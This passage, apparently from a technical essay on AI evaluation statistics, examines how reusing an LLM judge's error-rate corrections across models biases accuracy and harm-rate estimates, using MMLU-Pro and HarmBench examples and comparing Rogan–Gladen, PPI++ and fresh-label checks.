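where J is the old model's. A small λ protects against changes in the judge's errors, and a λ of 1/J protects against changes in the harm rate. No weight protects against both. For Rogan–Gladen, what remains is D/J, which is the bias Fiedler derives. Fiedler also shows that PPI++ can't escape by borrowing the same assumption. If it is to be unbiased with another model's labels, its weight has to be 1/J, and it becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

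In an earlier example, the judge had a specificity of 98% on one model and 97% on another, so the second looked about a third more harmful although both had a true harm rate of 1%. If the evaluator uses the first model's error rates to correct both, the Rogan–Gladen estimates are 1.00% and 2.13%, and the second model looks more than twice as harmful.

Fiedler simulated comparisons in which one model was truly 5 points more accurate than the other. With the judge's J at 0.3 on the weaker model, the bias of the reused Rogan–Gladen correction grew steadily as the gap in J between the two models widened. By the time the gap reached 0.3, the correction had a larger bias and lower coverage than the raw judge labels. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model stayed close to its nominal coverage across the range of J tested. The simulation favoured PPI++ because it met the method's assumptions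 exactly.

### A confident answer with the wrong sign

Fiedler then tried the methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, assessed whether the reasoning that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote for each question led to the right answer, with the final answer letter removed. The benchmark's answer key served in place of human labels. Qwen served as the existing model with labels, and Gemma 3 as the new model without any.

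In biology, Mistral Large had an estimated J of 0.382 on Qwen's answers but only 0.094 on Gemma 3's, and the interval for Gemma 3 included zero. Gemma 3 was the better model, at 76.6% against Qwen's 71.8%. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | – |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
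| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels, same total number | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The reused correction made an already wrong estimate much worse. It put Gemma 3's accuracy at 24%, about 52 points too low, and D/J accounts for about 46 of those points. Most of D came from the difference in the judge's sensitivity, which was 99% on Qwen's correct answers and 75% on Gemma 3's.

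PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval also missed the true difference. Chance seems to explain this miss better than Fiedler's view that no method is safe when J is so low. When J is near zero, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled questions, and the published figures imply that Gemma 3 led by about 13 points on those and by 4.8 on the rest.

The two judges' misses are also not independent evidence, because both corrections appear to have used the same random third of the questions.

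As a safeguard, Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. The difference gave a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where its interval included zero. Yet the reused correction in mathematics put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 15.6, when the models were practically level. Taken alone, Mistral Large's sensitivity had clearly changed (89% on Gemma 3, 95% on Qwen), but J also includes specificity, which was much less certain, and this hid the change. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore better. For a rare harm, specificity matters most, because D multiplies its change by 1 − θ.

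### The same failure with harm labels

The data from Wan and colleagues allow the same test on harmful responses. The HarmBench classifier flagged 17 of Llama-2's 22 harmful responses, with 6 false alarms, and 10 of Llama-3's 26, with no false alarms. Its J, pooled across both models, is 0.556. The table shows the results of applying several shared corrections to each model's 520 responses.

| Estimate | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
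|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Plug-in estimate | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| Pooled calibration table | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| Pooled PPI | 5.9% | 3.4% |
| Pooled Rogan–Gladen | 6.9% | 2.4% |
| Rogan–Gladen with Llama-2's error rates | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Every shared correction ranks the models in the wrong order. PPI shifts both rates equally, so the false gap stays at 2.5 points. Rogan–Gladen divides the gap by J, which widens it to 4.5 points. If Llama-3 had been a new release and the developer had reused Llama-2's error rates, Llama-3's estimated rate would have been 0.9%, when its true rate was 5.0%.

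These corrections use all 1,040 human labels, so a shortage of labels isn't the problem. Separate corrections estimated from the same labels would recover both human rates exactly.

Suppose people label a random 100 responses from each model, and the evaluator corrects each model's harm rate using PPI++ and the labels for that model. Both estimates are unbiased, with standard errors of about 1.5 points for Llama-2 and 1.8 for Llama-3. If the samples are independent, the difference has a 95% interval of about ±4.6 points. A typical interval would run from Llama-3 being 5.4 points more harmful to Llama-2 being 3.9 points more harmful.

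A sample of 100 human labels per model is large enough to make a confident false ranking unlikely, but far too small to show which model is safer. Detecting a true difference of 0.8 percentage points with 80% power would take about 6,300 human labels per model. The samples of 100 would also be little help in explaining why the classifier's flag rates differ. Each would contain four or five harmful responses, so the estimated difference in sensitivity would have a standard error of about 30 percentage points.

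### Testing whether a correction carries over

Landesberg and Narayan propose testing the assumption for each new system. The evaluator fits the curve from judge score to expected label on one system, then labels a small sample from the next and checks whether the average difference between label and prediction is zero. If it isn't, the evaluator either refits the curve or declines to report a level for that system. They recommend 50 to 200 labels per system.

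The experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five systems. The correction curve came from Llama 3.3 70B. It passed the test for the same model with a different random seed or system prompt, and for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a version instructed to give poor and confusing answers, overestimating that version's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The reference labels came from GPT-5, not from people, so the experiment tests whether one model's scores can predict another's. The failure was also a 31-point error, and a test that catches an error that large may easily miss the 1-point error that matters for a rare harm. In a smaller failure, GPT-4o mini graded its own code, and its calibrated scores were 6.5 points too high on average.

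When the test fails, Landesberg and Narayan prefer not to add the measured average difference back to the estimate, because that corrects only the average. But an evaluator estimating a harm rate needs only the average. If the fresh labels are a random sample, adding the difference back is PPI with the old curve as the predictor, and the result is unbiased however poorly the curve fits the new data. The confidence interval has to reflect the small number of fresh labels.

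### Scoring a new model without any human labels

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, go further and place a new model on a human scale before any person has seen its answers. Their method works with preferences between pairs of answers. People have already compared the older models, which gives each older model i a human score θᵢ. The chance that a judge prefers model i's answer to model j's is

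$$\sigma\bigl(c\,(\theta_i-\theta_j)+h(x_i,x_j)\bigr)$$

where σ is the logistic function, c is how strongly the judge responds to differences that people care about, and h is its bias towards features x of the answers, such as length. The older models have both human and judge comparisons, so the evaluator can estimate c and h from them. The judge's comparisons of the new model with older ones then determine the new model's score.

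Neyman orthogonality protects the estimate against noise in estimating the older scores, c and h, but not against a judge that treats the new model differently. The method assumes that c and h are the same for the new model, that the older answers cover the range of features in the new ones, and that the judge's scores don't favor a particular model beyond what the recorded features capture.

Zhou and colleagues took 20 models from Chatbot Arena and treated each in turn as new, hiding its human comparisons. The method placed models within 0.55 ranks of their human position on average, compared with 0.85 for the next best method. Its 95% intervals contained the human score for only 14 of the 20 models, when about 19 would be expected. Part of the shortfall may come from the human scores, which are themselves estimates. It could also arise if the judges had preferences that the features didn't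 capture. In a simulation where the features left out the judges' preference for length, the new model's rank shifted systematically.

A comparable method for harm rates would let sensitivity and specificity depend on a response's topic and style, and assume that they don't otherwise differ between models. That might have helped with Llama-3, since most of the harmful responses the HarmBench classifier missed were misinformation. But the published counts don't show whether it missed Llama-2's misinformation equally often, and finding this pattern required human labels for Llama-3.

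### A check with fresh labels

The practical course is to have people label some fresh, randomly chosen responses for each new model and each new period, and to test whether the judge's average error has moved. With ē for the average of Ŷ − Y in a sample, s² for its variance and m for the number of labels, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{\bar e_{\text{new}}-\bar e_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{new}}^2/m_{\text{new}}+s_{\text{old}}^2/m_{\text{old}}}}$$

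and a value beyond ±1.96 is evidence of a change. A new version of the judge is cheaper to check, because the evaluator can run it on the responses that people have already labelled, as long as nobody used those labels to tune it.

A check with few labels can detect only large changes in the judge's average error. The HarmBench classifier's average error was +0.2 points on Llama-2 and −3.1 on Llama-3. A test with 100 labels per model would detect that difference only about 30% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 370 labels per model. In the 1% case, a test with 200 fresh labels has 80% power only if extra false alarms raise the average error by about 5 points.

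A passed test is therefore a poor reason to go back to the old correction. The uncertainty about the new average error is also what makes the PPI interval wide, so the fresh labels can't check the old correction any more precisely than they can estimate a new one. Correcting the new model with its own labels is better whether or not the test finds a change. Reuse is easier to defend once the same judge has had similar error rates on many models, but its error rates on an unusual model can still differ.

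Labelling flagged responses makes the check for false alarms much more sensitive. Suppose the judge's flag rate rises from 2.88% to 3.87%. If specificity is still 98%, the extra flags are real harm and about 49% of all flags should be correct. If specificity has fallen to 97% and the harm rate is still 1%, only 23% of flags should be correct. About 30 labels on randomly chosen flagged responses will usually distinguish these cases, provided the evaluator has a precise estimate of the old specificity.

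Detecting misses requires human labels on unflagged responses as well as flagged ones. All ten of the Llama-3 responses that the HarmBench classifier flagged were harmful, so checking only those would have suggested that it made no errors. But it missed 16 harmful responses among the 510 it did not flag. A random sample of 100 of those 510 would include about three of the misses on average, and at least one 97% of the time.
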